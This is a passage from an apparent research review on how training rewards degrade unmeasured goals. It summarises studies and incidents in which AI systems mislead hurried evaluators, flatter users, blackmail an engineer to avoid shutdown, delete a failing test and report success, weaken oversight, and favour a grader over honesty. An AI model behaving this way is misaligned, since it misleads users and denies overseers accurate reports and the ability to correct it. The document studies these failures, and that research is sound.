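Developers who update the verifier face a related problem. *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* (Cieślak and Łubiński, 2026) studied tasks with two requirements, such as a correct answer in the correct format. Suppose a developer tests a format checker by how often it ranks a fully successful answer above a failed one, with ties counting as half. If a share q of the failures have the right format, even a perfect format checker scores only 1 − q/2, because it ties those failures with the successes. In the paper's maths experiment, q rose from 0.16 to 0.96 as the policy mastered the format.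 The real checker's score fell from 0.92 to 0.51, although it could still recognize badly formatted answers almost perfectly.

A developer might respond by retraining the checker on the policy's latest answers. These answers contain hardly any format errors, so the checker can lose its ability to detect them. In a test with electrocardiogram data, such retraining made the checker worse at detecting violations outside the policy's current answers. Cieślak and Łubiński recommend testing each requirement separately and keeping examples of old failures in the training data.

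### Attacking the rubric before training

Developers can also look for omissions before the policy can exploit them. In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) have one language model write a bad answer that meets every criterion in a draft rubric. If a second model confirms that the answer has a serious defect, a third revises the rubric. They accept the revision if the bad answer no longer gets full marks and a reviewing model finds that the other valid criteria are intact. The process can repeat for up to seven rounds. In one of their examples, the rubric for a question about the capital of France checks only that the answer is Paris. An answer that places Paris in Asia therefore gets full marks until the revision adds a check on the city's location.

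Yang and colleagues tested the rubrics on pairs of answers where one was known to be better. Rubrics written in a single attempt ranked the better answer higher 70.1% of the time, the best rival method managed 74.0%, and the revised rubrics reached 77.1%. Revision hardly lengthened the rubrics, so the gain did not come from longer lists. Accuracy was only 71.7% when the attacking model described possible defects instead of writing out a complete bad answer.

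They then trained three models on these rubrics, and this training gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons. The size of the benefit varied. In one test that corrects for answer length, a three-billion-parameter model had a win rate of 24.3% after training on the revised rubrics and 18.2% after training on single-attempt ones. For Qwen3-4B, the figures were 42.4% and 41.7%.

This repair deals with omission more directly than the others, because it can add a criterion for something the rubric left out. But it depends on language models to generate the defects and classify them as serious. A policy in training tries far more answers than a few rounds of attack can cover, so it may produce a defect that the attacking model never did.

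## Experiments that reward one goal and measure another

The most direct way to learn how training affects an unmonitored goal is to choose one in advance and measure it. Researchers train a model for one goal, such as correct answers or user approval, and track its performance on a second, unrewarded goal, such as honesty about what it doesn't know. Performance on the second goal often got worse in these experiments, but in some it stayed the same or improved.

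Any further training can change a model's behaviour, so comparing the model before and after training is not enough to isolate the effect of one goal. The better studies also train a control model in the same way for a different goal. For example, if accuracy falls by 8 points in a model trained on friendly replies and by 5 points in a model trained on neutral versions of the same replies, only 3 of the 8 points are due to friendliness.

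The kind of training also matters. With reinforcement learning, a model can find ways to score well that nobody demonstrated, whereas supervised fine-tuning trains it to imitate example answers. A third approach leaves the model unchanged and picks the highest-scoring of several sampled answers. The experiments below on guessing and on hurried evaluators used reinforcement learning. Most of the others did not, so they are weaker evidence about what a reward does.

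### Guessing and honest uncertainty

A reward for correctness alone encourages guessing. If a right answer earns 1 point and anything else earns 0, a guess with a 20% chance of being right earns 0.2 points on average, while "I don't know" earns 0. If a wrong answer loses 1 point, the same guess averages 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 points, so the model does better to abstain. In general, if a wrong answer loses c points, guessing scores higher on average than abstaining only when the chance of being right is above c / (1 + c). This threshold is 50% when a wrong answer loses 1 point and 90% when it loses 9.

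The right threshold depends on the user, though. Someone playing a quiz may welcome a guess that a doctor would not. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, therefore had the model answer every question and state its confidence, q, as a number from 0 to 1. Their reward is

reward = correct − (q − correct)²

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term is the Brier score, a standard measure of forecasting error. A wrong answer earns −1 if the model claims to be certain, but only −0.04 if it claims 20% confidence.

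The best confidence to state is the true probability of being right. If that probability is p, the average reward is

p − p·(1 − q)² − (1 − p)·q² = p² − (q − p)²

Only the last term depends on q, and it disappears when q equals p. The reward is then p², which is highest for the answer most likely to be right, so the model gains nothing by choosing a worse answer. For the guess with a 20% chance of being right, honestly reporting 20% confidence earns 0.04 on average, claiming 50% confidence earns −0.05, and claiming certainty earns −0.6.

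Other penalties can also make honesty the best policy for a given answer, but some of them give the model a reason to choose a wrong answer. With a logarithmic penalty, a model that honestly states its chance p of being right earns an average reward of p + p·ln p + (1 − p)·ln(1 − p), which is negative whenever p is between 0 and about 65%. The model could do better by giving an answer that is sure to be wrong and stating zero confidence, which earns 0. Damani and colleagues prove that their result holds for penalties with a suitable upper limit, which the logarithmic one lacks. They also warn that a model can exploit a reward for honest confidence alone, as used in some earlier work, in the same way.

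They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO and no drift penalty on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, where each answer requires facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of those paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked the information to answer. The control model trained on the same questions with a reward for correctness alone. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, after grouping answers by confidence. The last two columns average the results on six other question sets, including mathematics, science and trivia.

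| Training reward | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Accuracy elsewhere | Calibration error elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness and confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The same change in behaviour can explain why correctness-only training lowered calibration error on HotpotQA and raised it elsewhere. The trained model probably became even more confident, and its error fell on HotpotQA only because more of its answers were right. Its accuracy and calibration error add up to about 100% in both settings, as they would if it claimed to be certain every time, compared with about 93% for the untrained model. On HotpotQA, its stated confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

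Adding the confidence term lowered accuracy on HotpotQA by less than one point. Most of the reduction in error came from the reward rather than from having the model analyse its uncertainty. When Damani and colleagues prompted the model rewarded only for correctness to do this, its error fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the new reward had an error of 0.09 even without the analysis.

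An experiment on mathematics showed the same pattern. Correctness-only training lowered calibration error on mathematics from 0.39 to 0.26 but raised it on other subjects from 0.45 to 0.49. With the new reward, the errors were 0.10 and 0.25. In one variant, the researchers first had the model imitate 500 worked examples of reasoning about uncertainty. Its calibration error on other subjects fell further, to 0.18, but its accuracy on them fell to 43.8%, below the untrained model's 47.8%.

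Developers can therefore reward honesty about uncertainty with little extra work when they have an answer key. The main weakness of the evidence is that it comes from one small model. The repair was also incomplete. The average gap on unfamiliar questions was still large, at 0.21, and the model sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that contradicted each other.

### Approval from people with little time

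Without an answer key, developers often rely on human judgement, and people can approve wrong answers. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training makes people do this more often. Correctness is weakly checked here because it raises the reward only as far as evaluators, or a reward model that imitates them, can recognize it.

One task was to answer a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens by choosing between two options and arguing for the choice. The other was to write a program. The researchers trained a seven-billion-parameter model for each task with PPO. For the question task, they tried two reward models, one trained on human judgements of such arguments and the other on general chat preferences. For the programming task, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program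 that passed the two simplest tests for its problem. This imitated their evaluators, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study.

People then judged 250 answers from each model without knowing which model had written them. They had three minutes for a question and ten for a program, and earned more for correct judgements. The full set of tests (34 per program on average) and the judgements of readers without a time limit supplied the true answers. Correctness hardly changed with training, but approval rose:

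| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Wrong answers approved before training | Wrong answers approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general chat preferences | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, but the wrong programs had become harder to read and better at passing simple tests. One of the trained model's programs passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The original model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set, and its error was easier to find because the program was clearly structured. On the questions, the trained model's arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and used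 more plausible made-up evidence.

In a control experiment, Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead. Correctness improved, and people's approval of wrong answers rose much less, which shows that reinforcement learning itself was not the cause. The control also neglected an objective, because the reward for the multiple-choice questions depended only on which option the model chose. The explanations therefore stayed unconvincing, and evaluators often said they were unsure.

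The result can arise if some wrong answers score well because people miss their errors, even if the model does not intend to mislead anyone. The study's main weaknesses are that its models are small and now old, and that it did not vary how much time or expertise the evaluators had. The programming reward was also much cruder than a learned reward model, so the programming result mainly shows what happens when a developer rewards passing a couple of easy tests.

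### Why it can pay to be convincing

A simple calculation shows how approval can rise without better answers. Let a be the share of answers that are right, t the share of right answers that evaluators approve, and f the share of wrong answers that they approve. Then

approval = a·t + (1 − a)·f

Suppose half the answers are right, and evaluators approve 80% of the right ones and 40% of the wrong ones, so total approval is 60%. If the wrong answers become more convincing and evaluators approve 65% of them, total approval rises to 72.5%. At the original approval rates, the model would have to raise its accuracy from 50% to about 81% to get the same increase.

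As wrong answers become more convincing, the model also gains less from replacing them with right ones. Each extra point of accuracy adds t − f points of approval, which is 0.40 at first but only 0.15 once f has risen to 65%.

Evaluators make two kinds of mistakes, which need different remedies. Sometimes they overlook evidence they have, as when a reader misses a flaw in an argument. More time or training could help with that. In other cases they can't see the evidence at all. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) studies this second problem in RLHF under partial observability, where evaluators see only part of what happened.

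An evaluator who runs only three of a program's 34 tests can't see whether it would pass the other 31, and has to judge the program from those three results. Suppose half of all programs are right, every right program passes the three tests, and 30% of wrong programs do too. A program that passes is then right with probability 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.15), or about 77%, so it is reasonable to approve it. If training raises the share of wrong programs that pass to 80%, the probability falls to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.4), or about 56%, but an evaluator who doesn't know about the change will still assume 77%.

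The evaluator would not find the difference by thinking harder about the same three results. It needs either to see more, for instance by running the full set of tests, or to learn from a reference evaluation that a pass is now weaker evidence than it was. Similarly, if an AI agent does work elsewhere and the evaluator reads only its report, training can improve the report without improving the work.

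### Winning customers, voters and readers

Companies and campaigns may care more about sales or votes than about an evaluator's approval. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models to win over simulated audiences, then checked whether the messages stayed truthful. The models wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates, and social media posts about real news articles. GPT-4o-mini played 20 audience members with different personalities, who compared two messages and chose one.

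The researchers used supervised training, not reinforcement learning, to teach Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to imitate the message that most of the audience preferred. In a second version, called text feedback, they also trained the models to predict the audience's comments. GPT-4o checked the resulting messages for false or misleading claims.

The table gives the results for text feedback. The win rate is the share of audience choices the trained model won against its untrained version, in percentage points above 50%. The "flagged" columns give the share of messages with false or misleading claims. The last column comes from a repeat of the experiment in which the audience members had an age, income and education but no life story.

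| Task | Model | Win rate above 50% | Flagged before | Flagged after | Relative change | Change with second audience |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | +0.5 | 0.9% | 1.3% | +40% | +6% |
| Sales | Llama | +5.9 | 2.3% | 2.6% | +14% | +47% |
| Elections | Qwen | +3.0 | 5.7% | 7.2% | +27% | +8% |
| Elections | Llama | +4.9 | 5.1% | 6.4% | +26% | +2% |
| Social media | Qwen | +7.5 | 1.7% | 4.8% | +189% | +77% |
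| Social media | Llama | +2.4 | 7.8% | 5.5% | −29% | −3% |

False claims became more common in most cases, even though the models had instructions to be truthful. In one example, a news article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing, and the trained model's post said 80. On social media, however, Llama made fewer false claims after training. The large percentage increases mostly reflect small changes in rare events. With 1,024 products in the test, a rise from 0.9% to 1.3% is about four more misleading pitches. The paper's abstract pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different training methods.

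The experiment has no control model trained on messages picked for some other reason, so we can't tell how much of the change came from pleasing the audience. One result suggests that part of the change had another cause. When Qwen learned only to imitate winning sales pitches, the share of its pitches that were misleading rose from 0.9% to 1.4%, but it won hardly any more customers (+0.08 points). People also checked only 20 messages for each type of problem. That is too few to measure a small rate of false alarms, which matters when only 1 or 2% of messages really have the problem.

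The gain in appeal seems to be real, since human judges preferred the trained Llama model's product descriptions in 56.2% of 925 comparisons. The rise in populist language, such as describing opponents as enemies of the Constitution, was more consistent than the rise in falsehoods, appearing in both models and with both audiences. The evidence is therefore stronger for a change in style than for a general loss of truthfulness.

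### Changing people's minds

In a much larger study of persuasion, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 models about a political issue and measured how much their opinions changed. They then had a model with web search rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims from these conversations. On a sample of the claims, its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers.

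To make models more persuasive, the researchers trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict changes in opinion. At each turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 replies, and the system sent the one with the highest predicted effect. Choosing the best of n replies can shift the distribution of replies by a KL divergence of at most ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 1.6 for 12 replies. Reinforcement learning can shift the distribution much further unless the developer limits the shift.

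Even this mild selection pressure affected the open Llama models in the study. It moved opinions by an extra 2.32 percentage points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.22 points. Supervised training on about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations had the same aim, but it raised the share of accurate claims by 4.89 points and made no significant difference to persuasion.

The number of factual claims explains part of this pattern. The most persuasive conversations contained the most claims, whether or not the claims were true. The most effective of the eight instructions the researchers tried was to use facts and evidence. This instruction raised the number of claims per conversation by a March 2025 version of GPT-4o from fewer than 10 to more than 25, while the share that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. Inaccurate claims therefore rose from about 2 to more than 9 per conversation,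 and accurate claims rose from fewer than 8 to more than 15.

False claims seem to have been a by-product of this change, not the reason it worked. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a large Llama model to make up information, its claims became less accurate, but it was no more persuasive. Across all the conditions, conversations with more false claims were not more persuasive once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. If so, a developer might be able to add a fact-checking score to the reward without losing much persuasiveness, though the study did not test such a reward.

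The largest difference was between two versions of GPT-4o. The March 2025 version was 3.50 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, and its share of accurate claims was 12.53 points lower. This result is also the hardest to interpret, because OpenAI did not say how the two versions' training differed, so the comparison can't show which part of the training was responsible. The selection experiment is better evidence of cause, but its effect on accuracy was much smaller.

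### Warmer and less accurate

Accuracy can fall even when training involves no reward or selection. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) used only supervised fine-tuning. They rewrote chatbots' replies from real conversations with people to sound warmer while trying to keep the content the same. An earlier version, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), reports using 1,617 conversations with 3,667 replies. They then trained five models on the warmer replies, from an eight-billion-parameter Llama to GPT-4o.

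The warm models gave wrong answers more often on all four tests. The increase was 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. Across all the tests, warmth training raised the error rate by 7.43 points, after allowing for differences between models and tasks. The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35%, so the relative increase was often large.

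The gap grew to 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad, and to 11 points when the user stated a wrong belief, such as that the capital of France is London. Researchers call agreement with a user's wrong beliefs sycophancy, and OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in 2025 because of it.

As a control, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations with the replies rewritten in a cold style that was direct and emotionally neutral. Depending on the model and test, the cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. Fine-tuning on these conversations was therefore not enough to cause the loss. The warm models' answers were also shorter, but adjusting for length reduced the average effect only from 7.43 points to 6.99, so length was not the main cause.

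The researchers suggest that the link comes from the human writing that language models train on. People who want to seem kind often soften hard truths or avoid contradicting others, so a model that moves towards warm language may also pick up those habits. This differs from the conflicts in earlier sections because accuracy and warmth do not compete for reward, and a reply can be both kind and correct. However, if the rewriting softened some facts along with the tone, the models may have learned inaccuracy directly from the examples.

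A developer who used only standard tests as the reference evaluation would have missed most of the damage. The warm models did about as well as the originals on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge and a test of school mathematics, except that the smallest model dropped 8.6 points on the general knowledge test. The warm models also refused harmful requests about as often as the originals.

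### When good behaviour carries over

Training for one goal can also improve another. The best evidence comes from *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), in which Anthropic researchers tried to stop their model Claude Sonnet 4 from acting unethically to achieve a goal. They gave the model a strong goal in a fictional workplace and an unethical way to achieve it, such as blackmailing an engineer who planned to shut it down. The model misbehaved in 22% of these tests, averaged over three kinds of scenario.

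The researchers first used supervised training on about 10,000 dilemmas much like those in the tests, each paired with a response in which the model did not misbehave. They then tried responses that also explained the ethical reasons for the decision. Finally, they trained the model on a quite different task, advising users who faced their own dilemmas. In this task, the model had no goal to protect and took no action itself.

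| Training data | Amount of text (tokens) | Misbehaviour on the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Dilemmas like the tests, good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| Dilemmas like the tests, with reasons | 30 million | about 3% |
| Dilemmas like the tests, with reasons | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on the advice worked as well as training on 28 times as much text that resembled the tests. It also did better on a broader automated audit for many kinds of misbehaviour in other situations. Training on dilemmas like the tests lowered the test score without improving separate audits. Kutasov and colleagues consider such training risky because it makes a problem harder to detect while leaving much of it in place. In effect, it turns a reference evaluation into a training target, so the evaluation can no longer serve as a reference.

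The same thing happened with a released model. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on these test-like dilemmas, and its rate of blackmail was near zero. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had not trained on the dilemmas.

The quality of the answers mattered a lot. A model made the advice data by drafting each answer and then rewriting it to fit Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave and why. Without the rewriting step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%, hardly better than with no training, so the change of topic alone did not produce the improvement. The researchers think the model learned principles that apply in both settings, though they say they don't fully understand why their methods work.

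Some of their experiments did use reinforcement learning. In one, they took ordinary chat exercises that rewarded harmless answers, and added more varied instructions and descriptions of software tools that the model never needed. Behaviour on the workplace tests then improved faster, by a small but significant amount. In another, they trained models on documents about the constitution and then applied reinforcement learning. The improvement from the documents lasted, and behaviour kept getting better.

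These results are more encouraging than those on approval and persuasion, but here the reinforcement learning rewarded harmlessness, which is close to what the tests measured. The researchers chose those exercises because they seemed the most likely to reduce misbehaviour. They did not check whether good behaviour would persist under a reward that favours guessing, flattery or false claims, and they write that their methods would not stop a model from learning to hack rewards in training that encourages it. All the evidence comes from one company's models and tests.

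To join the two lines of work, researchers could give one copy of a model the ethical advice and another copy an equal amount of neutral text, then train both with reinforcement learning to win the approval of hurried evaluators. They could then compare how often each copy's wrong answers pass as right. If this happened less often with the first copy, it would show that teaching principles offers some protection for objectives that the reward measures badly or leaves out.

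## What developers and outside observers saw in real systems

Commercial AI systems have shown some of the same problems as the experiments. A chatbot trained partly on its users' ratings began to flatter them, and coding agents wrote code that passed automated tests but that project maintainers would not accept. The causes are harder to establish, because developers change many parts of training at once and rarely publish their rewards. Observing a system in real use can show that a problem occurs and how often, and comparing two versions of a model can show that an update introduced it. But finding out which reward was responsible requires retraining the model with only that reward changed, which outsiders usually can't do.

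### The GPT-4o update

On Thursday 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, the chatbot that about 500 million people were using each week. The release finished the next day. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI responded by changing the model's standing instructions on Sunday. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

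OpenAI published two accounts of what happened. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, which came out within days, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes the rewards in more detail. OpenAI trains its chat models on several reward signals at once, covering whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the Model Spec (the company's published statement of how its models should behave), and whether users like them. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also included changes meant to make better use of users' saved memories and of more recent data.

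Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but the company believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". OpenAI did not remove that signal, but in a weighted sum other signals can outweigh it. OpenAI has not published its weights, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the primary signal scores a frank answer 0.3 higher than a flattering one, while users' ratings score the flattering answer 0.5 higher. If the ratings have a weight of 0.4, they reduce the frank answer's lead by 0.2, to 0.1. Suppose a second change also reduces the lead by 0.2. The frank answer still scores higher with either change alone, but with both, the flattering answer scores 0.1 higher and training starts to favour it.

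Before the release, the results of OpenAI's offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of test questions, generally looked good. So did those of an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version. Some expert testers who talked to the model at length said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, although they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI's release process included no evaluation for sycophancy, even though the Model Spec explicitly discourages it and OpenAI staff had discussed the risk for some time. OpenAI released the model on the basis of the good test results despite the testers' unease, and later called this the wrong decision.

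The A/B test was a weaker check than it seemed. OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other things, and the update had just added the same kind of feedback to the reward. A model trained to get thumbs-up ratings should do well on a test that counts them, even if its answers are no better. In effect, only the testers judged the model's manner by a standard outside the reward.

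The rollback makes it fairly clear that the update caused the problem, because the earlier version had behaved better under the same conditions. We can't tell from it which part of the update was responsible, because OpenAI reversed all of it together. OpenAI describes its explanation as only an "early assessment". It says that saved memories made sycophancy worse in some cases, but that it has no evidence of a broad effect. User ratings plausibly contributed, given the experiments in which training for approval made wrong answers more convincing.

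Most of the changes OpenAI announced afterwards concern how it decides whether to release a model. It said it would add sycophancy evaluations and treat problems such as deception, unreliability and bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing and to let some volunteers try certain updates early. In its first account, OpenAI had also proposed changing the reward to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That would be a better proxy if OpenAI could measure it, but satisfaction months later is much harder to trace to a particular answer than a thumbs-up or thumbs-down is.

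### How DeepSeek rationed a preference reward

The Chinese company DeepSeek met a similar conflict while training its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, and dealt with it by limiting how long the weaker reward applied. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company used rules to check answers in mathematics, programming and logic, and reward models trained on preferences to score responses to general requests.

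The last round of reinforcement learning ran for 1,700 steps, and DeepSeek used the preference rewards only in the final 400 because it had found that longer training on them could lead to reward hacking. In one run with a reward model for helpfulness, the reward kept rising while the model's results on competitive programming problems, which served as the reference evaluation, got worse. The over-optimization experiments also suggest stopping early, but DeepSeek limited only the training on the preference rewards, not the whole run. The figure of 400 steps suited one model and one set of rewards, so other developers would have to find their own.

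DeepSeek also knowingly gave up some performance to make its model's reasoning easier to read. An earlier model had mixed languages in its reasoning, often Chinese and English, so the developers added a reward equal to the share of words in the intended language. They tested this reward on a smaller model with seven billion parameters. The model's language became steadily less consistent during training without the reward but stayed consistent with it. Adding the reward left mathematics results about the same and made programming results slightly worse. DeepSeek kept it because people prefer reasoning they can read.

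DeepSeek's comparison is better evidence about cause than the GPT-4o accounts, because DeepSeek trained with and without the language reward. It also shows that developers can deliberately accept a loss on a well-checked objective. If DeepSeek had judged the model only by its test scores, it would have dropped the language reward and kept the unreadable reasoning.

### Code that passes its tests

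Coding agents are AI systems that write and change software largely on their own. They are a good place to look for neglected objectives because a program can check whether code passes a set of tests, but a person has to judge whether the code can be maintained. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has compared test results with human judgements several times.

In the first comparison, METR's *Research Update* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried to resolve 18 issues in real software projects. Its code passed the tests written by the projects' maintainers, who decide what goes into the software, 38% of the time. Reviewers then examined 15 of its proposed code changes (pull requests) and found none fit to merge as it stood. The sample was small, with a margin of error of 19 percentage points on the pass rate, and the reviewers were METR's own staff.

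In a larger study by METR (2026), four maintainers from three established open-source projects reviewed 296 pull requests by five models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The requests addressed 95 issues from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark that scores code by running tests. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each change. They saw only code that had passed the benchmark's tests, and METR counted the rest as rejected.

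To find out how strict the maintainers were, METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these, so some of their rejections must reflect taste or changed standards. METR therefore divided every acceptance rate by 0.68, so a rate of 34% would become 50%. After this adjustment, the maintainers' scores were still 24 percentage points below the automatic ones on average, compared with 35 points before it. The maintainers would not have merged about half of the code that passed the tests.

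The gap also shows in the length of task a model can handle, measured by how long the task would take a person. The Decoder reports from METR's figures that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could manage tasks of about 50 minutes according to automatic scoring, but about 8 minutes according to the maintainers' decisions.

The reasons for rejection correspond to different faults in the checking. Some code passed the tests but did not solve the problem, or broke something elsewhere in the project. Here the tests measured the right objective badly. Other code worked but was verbose or ignored the project's conventions, and the tests measured neither problem. GPT-5 did substantially worse on code quality than the Anthropic models.

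METR's study does not show that training made code quality worse, because METR compared finished models and did not see how their developers had trained them. Code quality, which the benchmark leaves out, was the main improvement between Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The study provides strong evidence of a gap between automatic scores and the maintainers' scores, but only weak evidence that the gap was growing. Automatic scores seemed to rise 9.6 points a year faster than the maintainers' scores, but this difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when METR included only the best model at each time.

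The agents also had only one attempt, whereas a human developer would normally get comments and revise the code. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the faults. However, it asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which made acceptance easier. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is now more than a year old, and the results may not hold for its successors.

Code that a maintainer has accepted can still need fixing later. Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, followed 6,774 merged pull requests by five coding agents and 5,044 by people in the same projects over the same period. The odds that a merged change later needed a fix were 1.62 times as high for the agents. If 10% of the human changes needed a fix, about 15% of the agents' changes would. The same agent wrote the fix in about 70% of cases, so much of the extra work did not fall on people. The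 agents and the people may have worked on different kinds of changes, which could explain part of the difference.

METR's latest work, presented in November 2026, tested public models on tasks relevant to AI research, including some beyond coding that call for judgement. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes the results. In one task, the models had to design new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, the models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Meanwhile, the models' abilities in some other areas kept growing exponentially.

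This pattern is what we would expect if training most improves the skills that developers can check. But judgement might also improve slowly because it is harder to learn by any method. The results show that judgement lags behind coding, not that it is getting worse.

### Agents' reports about their own work

A coding agent usually ends by telling the user what it has done, and the user may have no time to check. Honest reporting is therefore a separate objective from working code. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) estimated how often agents fail to report honestly in ordinary use. The study, published in August by the research organisation Transluce, covered 8,600 real sessions. Some came from SWE-chat, a public collection of people's sessions with coding agents, and the rest from Transluce's own work.

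Zhang looked for agents that oversold their work, by making false or overconfident statements about it, and for agents that weakened the monitoring or review of their work without the user's permission. In one case of overselling, an agent had to convert a set of tests to a new system. It deleted a test that it could not get to work, then said that it had converted the tests.

A language model graded each session against a detailed rubric for each behaviour. Zhang and her colleagues revised the rubrics by hand, taking particular care to avoid false alarms in severe cases. A case counted as severe if the misbehaviour was blatant and persistent, showed malicious intent, or had serious consequences, such as damage that would be hard to undo.

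| Behaviour | Severe cases in SWE-chat | Severe cases in Transluce's sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Overselling | 1.8% of 4,788 | 0.1% of 3,627 |
| Weakening oversight | 1.9% of 4,990 | 0.0% of 3,671 |

A company that ran 1,000 sessions a month would get about 18 severely misleading reports at the SWE-chat rate and about one at Transluce's own rate. The difference is too large for either figure to describe coding agents in general. The two groups may have differed in their models, their tasks or how closely they supervised the agents, and the study can't separate the effects of these differences. It also can't rank the models, because each worked on a different, non-random set of sessions.

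One clear advantage of studying real sessions over testing is that the agent is less likely to behave well just because it has recognized a test. The disadvantage is that nobody assigned the rewards, as an experimenter would, so the cause of a behavior is harder to identify. An agent may oversell its work because training rewarded answers that looked successful, because it imitates people's cheerful summaries, or because it made an honest mistake about what it did. In the example of the deleted test, the agent mentioned the deletion in its reasoning shortly before leaving it out of the summary, so ignorance does not explain the omission. But the reasoning does not show what in training led the agent to leave it out.

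### Following what the grader is believed to want

Researchers with access to a developer's unfinished models can study the causes of a model's behaviour more directly. In July 2026, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deception by AI systems, published *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026). The paper examines whether training teaches a model to pursue the approval of its grader, the automated process that scores its outputs, instead of the goal the grader was meant to measure. It calls this tendency reward-seeking.

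Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a model that wants to please the grader and one that wants to do what its developers intended behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. The researchers therefore changed what the model believed about the grader. Their method has these steps:

1. Make two copies of the same model.
2. Train one copy on invented documents that describe a grader that rewards finishing the task, while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty.
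3. Train the other copy on matching documents with the two preferences swapped.
4. Give both copies the same task and compare what they do.

The first copy should be more honest if the model follows the leadership and ignores the grader, and the second should be more honest if it follows the grader, so the direction of the difference shows whose preference has more influence. The researchers didn't simply state the grader's preference in the prompt because many of the beliefs were implausible, and a capable model might have doubted them or guessed that it was in a test.

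They applied the method to checkpoints, or saved intermediate versions, from the training of OpenAI's reasoning model o3. In one task, the model had promised its supervisor something and could finish the work only by breaking the promise. The table shows how often it broke the promise. Each figure is based on about 300 attempts.

| Checkpoint | Believes grader rewards finishing the task | Believes grader rewards honesty | Difference |
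|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint's behavior depended far more on what it believed the grader rewarded, and it often stated the choice explicitly in its written reasoning. When it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, it broke the promise less often than the early checkpoint did, so it was not simply less honest. Before training on any of the documents, the early checkpoint had broken the promise much more often than the 40% and 24% in the table. The researchers suspect that reading so much about honesty made both copies more careful about promises.

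Tests of coding style gave similar results. The documents described trivial preferences, such as a preference for one of two equivalent ways to write a loop. Across 14 coding evaluations, the models' tendency to side with the grader over users or developers rose during training, though more on some evaluations than on others. The models' responses changed comparatively little when the documents set two other parties against each other, such as users and developers. This makes it less likely that the late checkpoints had just become better at absorbing any belief from documents.

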